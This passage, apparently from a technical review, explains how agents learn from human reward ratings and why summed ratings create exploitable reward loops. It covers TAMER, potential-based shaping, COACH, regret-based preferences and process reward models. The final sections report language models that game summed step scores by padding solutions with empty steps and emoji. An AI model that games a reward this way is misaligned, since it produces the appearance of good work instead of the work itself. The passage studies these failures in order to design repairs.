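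The simplest protection is to use a low γ. Designers were already doing this, apparently without noticing the pattern. According to Knox and Stone, γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, but earlier systems that learned from people mostly used values from 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER used 0.

Setting γ to 0 also makes learning much easier. The agent only has to predict the next rating, which is an ordinary problem of fitting a function to examples, without working out how its current choice affects later rewards. This is close to the right way to interpret ratings from someone who wants to mark each move as right or wrong.

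Praise for the wrong move can still mislead an agent with a low γ. If going back to room A gets a higher rating than entering the goal, a myopic agent will go back, and it may circle for as long as the ratings stay that way. Eggers and colleagues briefly tested TAMER in a small game where two-thirds of the feedback was praise, and the agent's score stayed at −18 or below for all ten episodes. Their remedy randomly turns some praise into blame, and it relies on a task reward to determine whether the trainer's praise is deserved.

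The larger drawback is that the trainer has to specify what to do everywhere. A myopic agent can learn to turn left at a certain square, but it can't learn that the water is worth reaching and then find its own way there. At a square nobody has rated, it can rely only on what the model predicts from nearby squares.

Knox and Stone measured this drawback with agents from their next experiment, in which far-sighted agents also learned the task. They tested the agents that had reached the water five times in training by blocking the shortest route near the end. Of the 19 such agents with a γ of 0.99, nine found another way to the water within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did so with a γ of 0.9, and none did with a lower γ.

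Knox and Stone also started the agents from ten squares off the usual route. Of the 19 agents with a γ of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Agents with a lower γ did so less often. They acknowledge that some of this difference may come from experience, because the far-sighted agents may have visited more of those squares during training.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

These far-sighted agents succeeded because of one change to the task. When the frog reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and the agent treated the next trip as part of the same run. Ratings from that next trip therefore counted towards the value of finishing the current one.

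In the episodic version, the agent receives no more praise after it reaches the goal. Suppose every step earns half a point and γ is 0.99. An agent that takes the 19-step route collects about 8.7 points, while one that never finishes collects 50. If the task continues after the goal, both collect 50, so the surplus no longer affects the choice between them.

A surplus that is the same at every step therefore satisfies the rule for potential-based shaping, as long as the task never ends.

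Real ratings also vary from step to step, so a continuing task can still contain cycles with positive total reward. But the route through the goal is now a cycle too, and a far-sighted agent will take it if no other cycle gives more reward per step. A trainer can meet this condition much more easily than they can make the rewards around every cycle sum to zero.

The change also suits people who use ratings to say which moves are right. Suppose every right move gets +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5. Only an agent that always makes the right move can earn the maximum of 0.5 per step, so the right behaviour is best at any γ below 1. The dog that earned a full point by walking a six-step loop through the garden would average only about 0.17 per step, compared with 0.5 for repeatedly walking to the house. The change wouldn't help people who praise the dog for stepping onto any path tile, because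 walking up and down the path would earn as much as going to the house.

Knox and Stone tested the continuing version with 107 trainers, using the same grid and values of γ. With a γ of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Far-sightedness clearly no longer ruined the training, though the differences between the groups are too small to show that 0.99 was best. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent from human reward.

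The link between praise and failure also disappeared. With a γ of 0.9 or less, agents that received a higher ratio of praise to punishment now did better, as one would expect. With a higher γ, there was no clear relationship between the ratio and performance.

The change also helped when the map had a pit. Knox and Stone placed the pit closer to the start than the water, and sent the frog back to the start when it reached either one. With a γ of 0.99, VI-TAMER agents did significantly better in the continuing version than in the episodic one on all three measures, including how many agents reached the water ten times.

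A designer can use this method even if the real task ends, because only the agent's calculation has to continue. The designer can get the same effect by adding γ times the value of the starting state to the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then has to know that value, which changes as the trainer gives new ratings.

### Why agents stay where they were praised

VI-TAMER updates every state on the map many times per step, which is possible with 30 squares but not with millions. Most practical methods concentrate on states that the agent has visited or could soon reach. Knox and Stone built a second planner to test whether the continuing version would still work under this restriction. It simulates routes of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them.

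This planner did much worse. With a γ of 0.99 in the continuing task, its agents took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER, and fewer of them reached it ten times. The planner also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this caused the difference, since four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

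They think the cause is again the surplus of praise. All values start at 0. As the trainer praises the agent, the values of nearby squares rise, while distant squares that the planner hasn't updated stay at 0. With half a point of praise per step and a γ of 0.99, familiar squares can reach a value of 50. The agent therefore stays among them, even if the route to the water would bring more reward. The trainer can't correct this by praising the right squares near the water, because the agent never goes there.

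Making the task continue doesn't solve this problem. With the local planner, agents did about equally well in the continuing and episodic versions. Success may have lasted longer in the continuing version, where 4 of the 11 agents that managed a perfect trip early on later got worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. With so few agents, that difference could be chance.

Results were somewhat better with the car. Knox and Stone reran the 19 fixed reward models with the car returning to the start after each success, using a learner that also updates mainly the states it visits. At a γ of 0.99, this saved an average of 153 steps per attempt. These models had the advantage of ratings from complete trips to the top, so they already contained praise for the last part of the route. Agents still did badly when γ was above 0.9.

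In the episodic version of the map with the pit, more agents reached the water ten times with the weaker planner than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the cycles that gave net positive reward. Similarly, people in the dog experiments had the least success teaching the learners that were best at maximising reward. But a weak planner is a poor safeguard, because any improvement to it could bring the cycles back.

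An agent can be made to leave familiar squares by starting it with high values everywhere, so that unexplored places look attractive. But it would then explore almost the whole map, often against the trainer's feedback, and would seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone propose a milder version, which they did not test, in which the agent starts by expecting an average amount of praise everywhere. Ordinary praise would then no longer make a familiar square look better than an unknown one.

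## Ratings that compare an action with what was expected

Like the agent that Knox and Stone proposed, a rater could compare each step with what they expected before pressing the key. "Good" would then mean "better than I expected of you", and a step that only met expectations would receive no reward. If people rate this way, their ratings come very close to potential-based shaping.

### Advantage as task reward plus shaping

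The *advantage* of an action is the difference between its Q-value and the value of the state in which the agent takes it:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Both numbers assume that the agent otherwise follows the policy that the rater uses for comparison. When every action has a certain outcome, Q(s, a) is the reward r for the step plus γ times the value of the next state s′. Therefore

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

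Advantage is the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential. The potential must be zero where an episode ends, and it is, because no reward follows an end state. A rater who knew the values and reported advantage exactly would pass the loop test after the tester subtracted the task reward.

The rater can be wrong about the values, because shaping preserves the best policy whatever the potential. Someone who overrates room B will praise the step into it too warmly and punish the step out of it too harshly, and the two errors cancel. But the rater has to use the same estimate of a situation when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it.

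Now suppose the rater compares each step with the best policy. In the corridor, the task reward for reaching the goal is 10 and γ is 0.9, so room B is worth 10 and room A is worth 9.

| Step | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 | −1.9 |
| B to G | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | 0 |

When ratings compare an action with the best policy, no rating is above zero, because no action can beat that policy. The agent therefore can't earn positive total reward by repeating a loop of actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the highest reward available in every state is zero, the best policies are exactly those that always take a zero-reward action, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. This holds for any discount factor, so the rater wouldn't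 have to know how far ahead the agent looks.

Such a rater would speak up only to complain, but most people also praise right moves. If they add the same amount of praise to every step, the agent can again earn more by looping than by going to the goal. With γ at 0.99, the three ratings are 0, −0.199 and 0. If the rater adds 1 to each, walking between A and B forever returns about 90, compared with 1.99 for going straight to the goal.

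### The same step from a good dog and a bad dog

Praise makes more sense if people compare a learner with its own usual behaviour, because a step that is routine for a skilled learner is progress for a beginner. If they do, similar raters should rate the same step differently depending on what the learner did before. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

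They asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

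People then rated every step of three walks on a slider from −50 to 50. On two walks the dog behaved as its label suggested, but on the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step of that walk.

| How the dog had walked before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad walks differed from those in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ detectably from each other. A reward function that gives each step one fixed number can't describe the ratings in all three groups.

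Two of the groups fit the idea of advantage. The detour is an improvement for a dog that used to cross the green squares, and a lapse for a dog that used to take the shortest route. But the "alright" dog only did what it had always done, so its advantage was zero, yet people gave it the lowest average rating. Perhaps they felt that it should have improved after two walks, and compared it with what they hoped for instead of what it usually did. The label "bad" may also have made people more encouraging in general, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from a comparison with past behaviour.

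The people who rated single moves by unfamiliar dogs give another reason to doubt that ratings measure advantage, because they had no past behaviour to compare the moves with. If they had rated every move by its advantage over a single imagined standard, no loop of moves could have had a total above zero, yet almost all of them created a positive reward cycle. Advantage seems to describe how people's ratings shift as a learner changes better than it describes the ratings themselves.

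### A learner that treats ratings as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues also built a learning program around this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic program, the actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic.

The policy gives each action a probability, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After a rating f, COACH changes each parameter by

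learning rate × f × (slope of the action's probability) / (the action's probability),

where the slope is how fast the probability rises as the parameter rises. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The division makes up for the fact that the agent takes common actions more often, so they also receive more ratings.

COACH doesn't add up future ratings, so it gains nothing by going round a loop to collect praise. If the ratings on average equal the advantage under the current policy, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. The ratings can also be too high or too low by an amount that depends only on the state, as when a person is a little too generous about every action, without changing what COACH eventually learns.

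For the guarantee to hold, the rater still has to make a difficult judgment about what an action will lead to if this particular learner keeps following its current policy. To judge this exactly, the rater would have to "peer inside" the learner. In practice, people have to infer the policy by watching the learner act.

Advantage does explain why praise might fade. As the agent adopts a good action, the value of the state rises towards that action's Q-value, and the difference shrinks to zero. People's praise also faded in the dog task, which neither the incentive account nor the signalling account had predicted. Under advantage, a half-right action also deserves praise while it improves on the agent's usual behaviour, and blame once the agent can do better.

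MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts.

Fading praise could even make TAMER unlearn a behavior. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. TAMER had used the single reward to update its estimate of the value of staying still, which fell below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes that action more likely.

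One of the researchers did all the training in the robot tests, deliberately varying the praise and gradually reducing it. The tests therefore show that COACH works with a trainer who knows what kind of feedback it requires, but not how well it would work with other people's ratings.

### Ratings from different stages

A learner that adds up ratings needs all of them to come from the same potential. If the rater compares each step with the learner's current policy, the potential is the value of that policy. While the policy stays fixed, so does the potential, and the best policy for the task is also the best policy under the ratings, however badly the learner behaves.

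But the values of the states change as the learner's policy improves, so a reward model fitted to ratings from throughout training can combine steps from different potentials.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor can also stand still in room A. A beginner stands there forever, although it would enter the goal if someone put it in room B. Under the beginner's policy, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. Under the expert's policy, A is worth 9 and B is worth 10. With γ at 0.9, a rater who reports exact advantages gives these ratings:

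| Step | Rating for the beginner | Rating for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still in A | 0 | −0.9 |
| A to B | +9 | 0 |
| B to A | −10 | −1.9 |
| B to G | 0 | 0 |
| One lap from A to B and back, discounted | 0 | −1.71 |

An agent trained on either column learns to go to the goal. Now suppose the rater saw the step from A to B mainly while the agent was a beginner, and saw the step back only later, when the agent had become an expert and made an occasional random move. The reward model stores +9 for the step forward and −1.9 for the step back. One lap from A to B and back then earns 9 − 1.71 = 7.29, and repeating it forever returns about 38.4. Going straight to the goal returns 9, so the agent walks back and forth instead, even though every rating was an exact advantage when the person gave it.

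Pooling early and late ratings would do no harm if every step had the same mixture of them, because the average of several potentials is itself a potential. In this example, a lap would then earn about −0.86. In ordinary training the mixture varies because a learner makes different moves at different stages. People's ratings can also change a lot between stages; the average rating for the first step of the dog's detour went from positive to negative.

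### Potentials that change while the agent learns

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the shaping theorem to potentials that depend on when the agent visits a state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is the same one that it loses on leaving, so the intermediate terms still cancel.

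Agents can learn the best route even if the potential never stops changing. Devlin and Kudenko trained agents in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away. They ran each condition 100 times, for 1,000 episodes each time. The agents still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than without shaping.

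A person who rates every step live can therefore change their mind. Suppose the agent in the corridor goes from A to B as a beginner and receives +9. The rater then decides it has become an expert and rates the step back −1.9. If the agent keeps circling, it receives 0 for each later step forward and −1.9 for each later step back. The later penalties exactly cancel the original gain, so circling returns 9 − 9 = 0, while going on to the goal after the first step returns 9. Circling produces a net gain only when a reward model stores the +9 and gives it again on every lap.

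However, when a rater gives live ratings, they must subtract the same value when the agent leaves a room that they added when it arrived. Suppose the learner improves while it is in room B, and the room's value rises from 8 to 10. The rater added 8 when the agent came in and should subtract 8 when it leaves, but a rater who uses the current advantage will subtract 10. Some ratings will therefore be too low while the learner is improving. This can't give the agent a net gain for going around a loop, but it can make a good route look worse than it is.

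Bahrpeyma adds that the theorem doesn't automatically cover a potential that depends on the learner's own policy. Even if a guarantee holds for a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, it may not hold for the original task. He also notes that when shaping rewards are recalculated for stored steps, using an old potential for the state the learner left and a new one for the state it reached breaks the cancellation. Using the current potential for both restores the ordinary form for as long as that potential stays fixed.

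A program can do the second only if it has the potentials. A person's rating of +9 could come from values of 0 and 10 or from many other pairs. To update old ratings, the program would need to estimate the values or ask the person again.

### Judging the two ends of a stretch

People may find it easier to judge a whole stretch of behaviour than to keep such accounts for each step. If we add up the advantages of all its steps, the values in between cancel. Without discounting, the total is

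task rewards collected + V(end) − V(start).

When the comparison is with the best policy, *regret* is the same quantity with its sign reversed. It measures how much return the agent gave up. A person can get the total right by considering how much reward the agent collected and how much its prospects improved or worsened from start to end.

Most programs that learn from comparisons of clips are designed on the assumption that people judge only by *partial return*, the sum of the task rewards within the clip. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a person who judged by partial return would have no preference. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to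 undo them.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which assumption fits people better. They taught online workers a game in which a delivery van moved around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Moves cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

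They used each assumption to predict the answers, and measured the error with cross-entropy loss. Giving both clips an even chance every time results in a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, so regret did better, although neither predicted people's answers very precisely. One reason is that people could answer "same", and no prediction can have a loss below 0.69 on that answer.

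Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return (the money earned), people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They did this in a game designed to make the best route hard to work out from most squares.

Regret keeps a loop from producing a net gain by subtracting V(start). The 2022 analysis combined the start and end values into one number, so it doesn't show whether people made that subtraction. Someone who looked only at where the van ended up might have given many of the same answers. In the dog task, a large group of raters did something similar, rating each move by the kind of tile the dog stepped onto.

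### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

If people compare clips by regret but a program learns rewards on the assumption that they compare by partial return, it ends up using an estimate of each action's advantage as the reward. Knox and colleagues asked in 2023 how much harm this does. A perfect estimate does no harm, because advantage is the task reward plus a shaping term.

The shaping can also speed up learning. In 100 grid tasks, the researchers estimated the advantages from 100,000 simulated comparisons per task. An agent that learned by trial and error needed less experience when it was rewarded with these estimates than when it was given the true task reward.

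But comparisons between clips of the same length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. Adding one raises both totals equally, so the predicted answers stay the same. The program may settle on any constant, which means a task that subtracts a point per step can become one that adds a point per step. The agent then avoids the goal to keep collecting points. This loop comes from the fitting, even if the person's comparisons were perfectly consistent.

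To see when such errors matter, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on 90 very small grids, again with simulated comparisons based on regret. They compared an agent that added up the estimated advantages over time with one that simply took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The agents' performance differed in only 75 tests. In 73 of these, the loop with the highest total estimated advantage correctly predicted which agent would do better. If that total was positive, the first agent never finished, which hurt its performance on the grids where finishing was best. On a third of the grids, the best behaviour was to keep looping forever.

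The constant is easier to determine if the clips include steps after the end of an episode, each with a reward of zero. On 30 larger grids, adding these steps brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero, its correct value, but not all the way. The researchers also warn that a bias towards ending the episode or towards prolonging it often remains.

A program generated all the comparisons in the 2023 study, so the study measures the effect of estimation errors when the rater is ideal. Human raters would add their own inconsistencies.

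### Can people learn to judge by regret?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people make these comparisons. In their first experiment, they showed people either the regret or the partial return of each clip, without telling them to use it. There were 39 to 43 people in each group. People's choices moved towards whichever number they saw (p < 0.01 for both).

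A program can display these numbers only if it already knows the task reward, so in a second experiment the researchers taught people to do the calculation themselves (ten people per group). The lesson on regret used the formula above, which adds the value of where the van ended to what it collected, then subtracts the value of where it began. People's choices again moved towards the method they had learned (p < 0.01). With instruction, people can use differences in value on a small map where they know what everything is worth.

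The skill did not clearly carry over to another game. Ten people learned to calculate regret with the van and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Their answers fitted regret no better than those of an untrained group. The researchers suspect these people were tired, because they reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to use partial return. A program still learned better behaviour from the regret-trained group's answers than from the untrained group's.

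There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained people already tended to answer according to regret. Their answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. This agrees with the 2022 result and suggests that people consider prospects without being told to, at least when they know the task.

Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05), but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not detectably move them towards regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

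Like the 2022 study, these experiments can't show whether people subtract the value of the starting state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both clips in a pair start in the same state, so that value is the same for both and can't affect the choice. The trained group learned to subtract it, but their answers would be the same whether or not they did. A better test for positive cycles would use pairs with different starts and the same end, and check whether people give less credit to a van that began closer to its destination.

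Other researchers question how much people know about the values. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy replace the true value of the end state with whatever future reward the person believes will follow. They show that a program can work out the person's goals whatever those beliefs are. This fits the shaping theorem, which also holds when the potentials are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model that falls between the partial return and regret models. It allows for people looking beyond the rewards in a clip, but is meant to avoid some of the regret model's assumptions about them.

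*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between regret and partial return by comparing whole runs. If two runs start and end in the same states, and every action has a certain outcome, the values of those states cancel and both measures give the same preference. However, the program has to work out which steps in a long run deserve the credit. If it gives too much to a repeatable step, the agent can still gain reward by looping.

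### When the end of a run counts for more than its length

Partial return and regret both assume that people judge a whole stretch by summing over its steps. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues found a clear exception in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose slowly to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. About two-thirds of the 32 participants said they would rather repeat the longer trial.

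Adding up the pain of each moment can't explain this choice, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. A difference in what lay ahead when each trial ended doesn't explain it well either, since both ended with the hand out of the water. The researchers concluded that people remember such an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last moments, and that its length matters little. This pattern is now called the *peak-end rule*.

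A rater who judged an agent's runs by this rule might not reward circling. Suppose the agent walks from A to B and back ten times before entering the goal. If the laps contain nothing memorable, the run has the same peak and end as a direct run, so it gets the same score. A program that splits the scores into step ratings would then have to make the ratings in each lap add up to zero, as potential-based shaping requires when there is no discounting.

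The peak causes more trouble. Suppose a rater gives a direct run a 6, and a detour with one impressive moment raises the score to 8. The rater would still give 8 to a run with ten such detours, because the peak is no higher. A reward model that assigns each step a fixed number, and was trained only on runs with one detour or none, will add 2 for each detour, and so 20 for ten.

In principle, a potential could handle this if each state included a record of the best moment so far, because the detour would then raise the potential only once. Most reward models take the current state and action as input and keep no such record.

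It is unclear how far the rule applies to ratings of agents. The participants in the cold-water study were remembering their own pain, while a rater watches an agent act and can often replay the clip. The people who rated the van had also learned that every move cost money, which gave them a reason to notice length. Someone who scores a long run from memory, with no stated cost per step, is more like the cold-water participants.

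## Step-by-step ratings of language models

Someone who scores a long run from memory may lose track of its length. But when a language model solves a maths problem in writing, every step stays on the page, so a person can look back and rate the solution line by line. A *process reward model* is a reward model fitted to these step ratings, and it can then rate the steps of new solutions. A written solution can go on too long, although it can't circle back to an earlier position as a dog or a simulated car can.

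### What the labellers were asked

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to read solutions to primary-school word problems and mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the solution would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled the steps before it "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Each label therefore describes the solution up to that point rather than the step alone.

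For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected a much larger set, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

The data files record these labels as +1, 0 and −1. In an example from OpenAI, which published the dataset, the model has to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first restates the aim, then writes that it could factor both numbers, and the labeller gave each of these steps a 0. The third step gets the factors of 200,000 wrong, so the labeller gave it −1 and stopped there, although the solution had 16 steps.

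In the first phase of the work, labellers built solutions one step at a time. The model proposed several next steps, and the solution continued from one rated positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The model produced these idle steps even though nobody was rewarding it for stalling.

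The written instructions for the second phase explicitly covered stalling. In a problem about the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, for example, labellers could give the top mark to the first several powers of 2. But if the solution kept listing powers without identifying the pattern, they were supposed to switch to neutral. They were supposed to give a negative label to a step that made the solution go in circles.

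### How well raters agree

Uesato and colleagues had two people label some of the same solutions. On the training problems, the labellers agreed 92 per cent of the time about where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers had already removed raters who often disagreed with others on these problems.

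Agreement was weaker on solutions with the right final answer. Raters agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether every step was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two raters could agree often just by passing nearly everything. The researchers suggest that mistakes in these solutions can be subtle, while a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake.

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test problems. This threshold doesn't measure how often labellers agreed. The test also checked whether people identified the incorrect steps, so it gives little evidence of how reliably they distinguished correct steps that made progress from correct steps that didn't.

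That distinction may be the hardest to make. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions, and a stronger model checked the labels. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where they had to judge whether the step added useful new information. Only a tenth of the checked steps were reasoning steps, however. When the researchers labelled 50 runs by hand, their labels matched the first model's on 84 per cent of steps overall.

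### From labels to a reward

A process reward model reads a solution up to a given step and predicts that step's label, usually as a probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used these probabilities only to choose between finished solutions. They multiplied the probabilities of all the steps in each solution and picked the solution with the highest product. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, they picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time.

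They counted neutral steps as positive. Counting them as negative, or using the lowest step probability instead of the product, changed the result by less than one percentage point. So whether a correct step makes progress hardly matters when choosing between finished solutions. Padding a solution with extra steps also can't raise the product of its step probabilities, because no probability is above 1.

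Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, so if each step's reward is a probability, the total grows with every extra step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that avoids this by using the logarithm of each probability as the reward. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so every step lowers the total slightly. Five steps with a probability of 0.98 each total about −0.10, and ten such steps total about −0.20. This favors short answers, but an empty answer scores 0, the highest possible total, so the model also needs a separate reward for solving the problem. A trainer who punishes every step creates the same incentive to end the episode in any way possible.

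Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode so that step scores were not added up. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the model then learned to imitate the chosen steps. Like TAMER, this method has a discount factor of 0. It reduced wrong final answers from 14.1 to 12.9 per cent when the same kind of reward model also chose among the finished solutions. The share of correct answers with faulty reasoning stayed about the same, going from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent.

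### A transcript never returns to an earlier state

When a language model solves a problem, its state is, in theory, everything written so far. Each new step makes the text longer, so the model can never return to an earlier state. Even if it repeats a sentence, the state is new because the text now contains two copies.

The possible texts form a tree, with the problem at the root and a branch for each possible next step. A tree has one fewer move than it has states. The formula for the number of independent conditions, E − V + 1, therefore gives zero, and any step ratings at all pass the test for loops. Without discounting, the potential is simply the running total of the ratings. With discounting, each potential follows from the one before:

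Φ(next) = [rating + Φ(current)] / γ.

The ratings can still break the rule at the end of a solution, where the potential must be zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition for potentials that depend on the whole history of a conversation. A running total of the ratings is not zero when the solution ends, so it stays in the model's reward unless the last step subtracts it.

Suppose each sound step earns +1, each wrong step earns −1, a correct final answer earns a task reward of 1, and γ is 1.

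| Solution | Sum of step ratings | Task reward | Return | Return if the last step takes back the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps, right answer | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten sound steps, right answer | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Nine sound steps, then a wrong answer | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the long wrong solution scores higher than the short right one. The theorem would require a shaping reward of −4 for the last step of the five-step solution and −9 for the last step of the ten-step solution. A rater judging whether the last step is correct has no reason to give either number.

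A language model can pad its answer with restatements to collect reward, much as an agent can go in circles. The two are equivalent if we treat texts that have established the same facts as the same state. A restatement then starts and ends in the same state, so if it gets a positive rating, the model can keep restating to collect more reward. Without discounting, potential-based ratings would have to give a restatement exactly 0. PRM800K's labellers were told to give that rating, but padding earns reward again when a program counts neutral steps as positive.

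Even if neutral steps keep their 0, a model could still earn reward for dead ends, because the same instructions allow a sensible attempt to get the top mark even if it later turns out to lead nowhere. A model could try and abandon one reasonable approach after another and get the top mark for each, unless the labeller decides that it is going in circles.

Honest labellers also approve more steps than they reject. They judged 73.1 per cent of the steps in PRM800K correct, although only 14.2 per cent of the solutions ended correctly. This is partly because the researchers deliberately collected convincing wrong solutions, which can contain many good steps before the first error. If the labels are summed as rewards, a wrong solution can therefore receive a positive total even when every label is accurate.

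### When a program adds up the scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does when it can collect this sum. They trained a small language model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, and in some runs added the scores of a process reward model. The labels came from an automatic check, so the experiment didn't test human ratings.

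They used the labelling method of *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Another model continued the solution eight times from each step, and they counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such labels are often wrong because the model continuing the solution also makes mistakes.

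Adding these labels up has a more basic problem. They estimate how promising the solution is after each step, so they are values of a potential rather than differences between values. An idle step after a promising beginning gets full marks because the solution is still just as promising. The people who praised a dog for stepping onto any path tile made the same error.

The language model soon exploited this by writing longer solutions filled with short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the late steps scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but each still added to the return because its score was above zero. The total reached 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps.

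*Clip*, one of two repairs that Gao and colleagues tried, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.78. Padding with steps that score above the threshold therefore adds no reward, and padding with steps that score below it reduces the total.

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last earns only the reward for the answer. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. These add up to 0.9 from the first step onwards and 0.8 from the second onwards. Apart from the reward for the answer, the rewards from any step before the last onwards therefore add up to that step's score, whatever the model writes afterwards.

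| Reward used in training | Correct answers on the MATH test (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30 |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The figure for summed scores is from early in training, before performance fell further. The repairs removed the harm, but even the best of them scored less than one point higher than the reward for correct answers alone. Some simpler remedies were less reliable. When the researchers padded solutions artificially, dividing the total by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed amount for each step could still give some kinds of repetition a higher score than the proper solution.

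Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction. The return from a step depends on that step's score, so training still pushes the model towards steps that the reward model scores highly, much as in TAMER. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Delta leaves the best policy unchanged.

### A reward model trained on human labels

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their process reward model on the human ratings in PRM800K, so their experiments are more relevant to human feedback. When they trained a language model on the sum of the reward model's scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the language model's average score on five sets of maths problems had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training.

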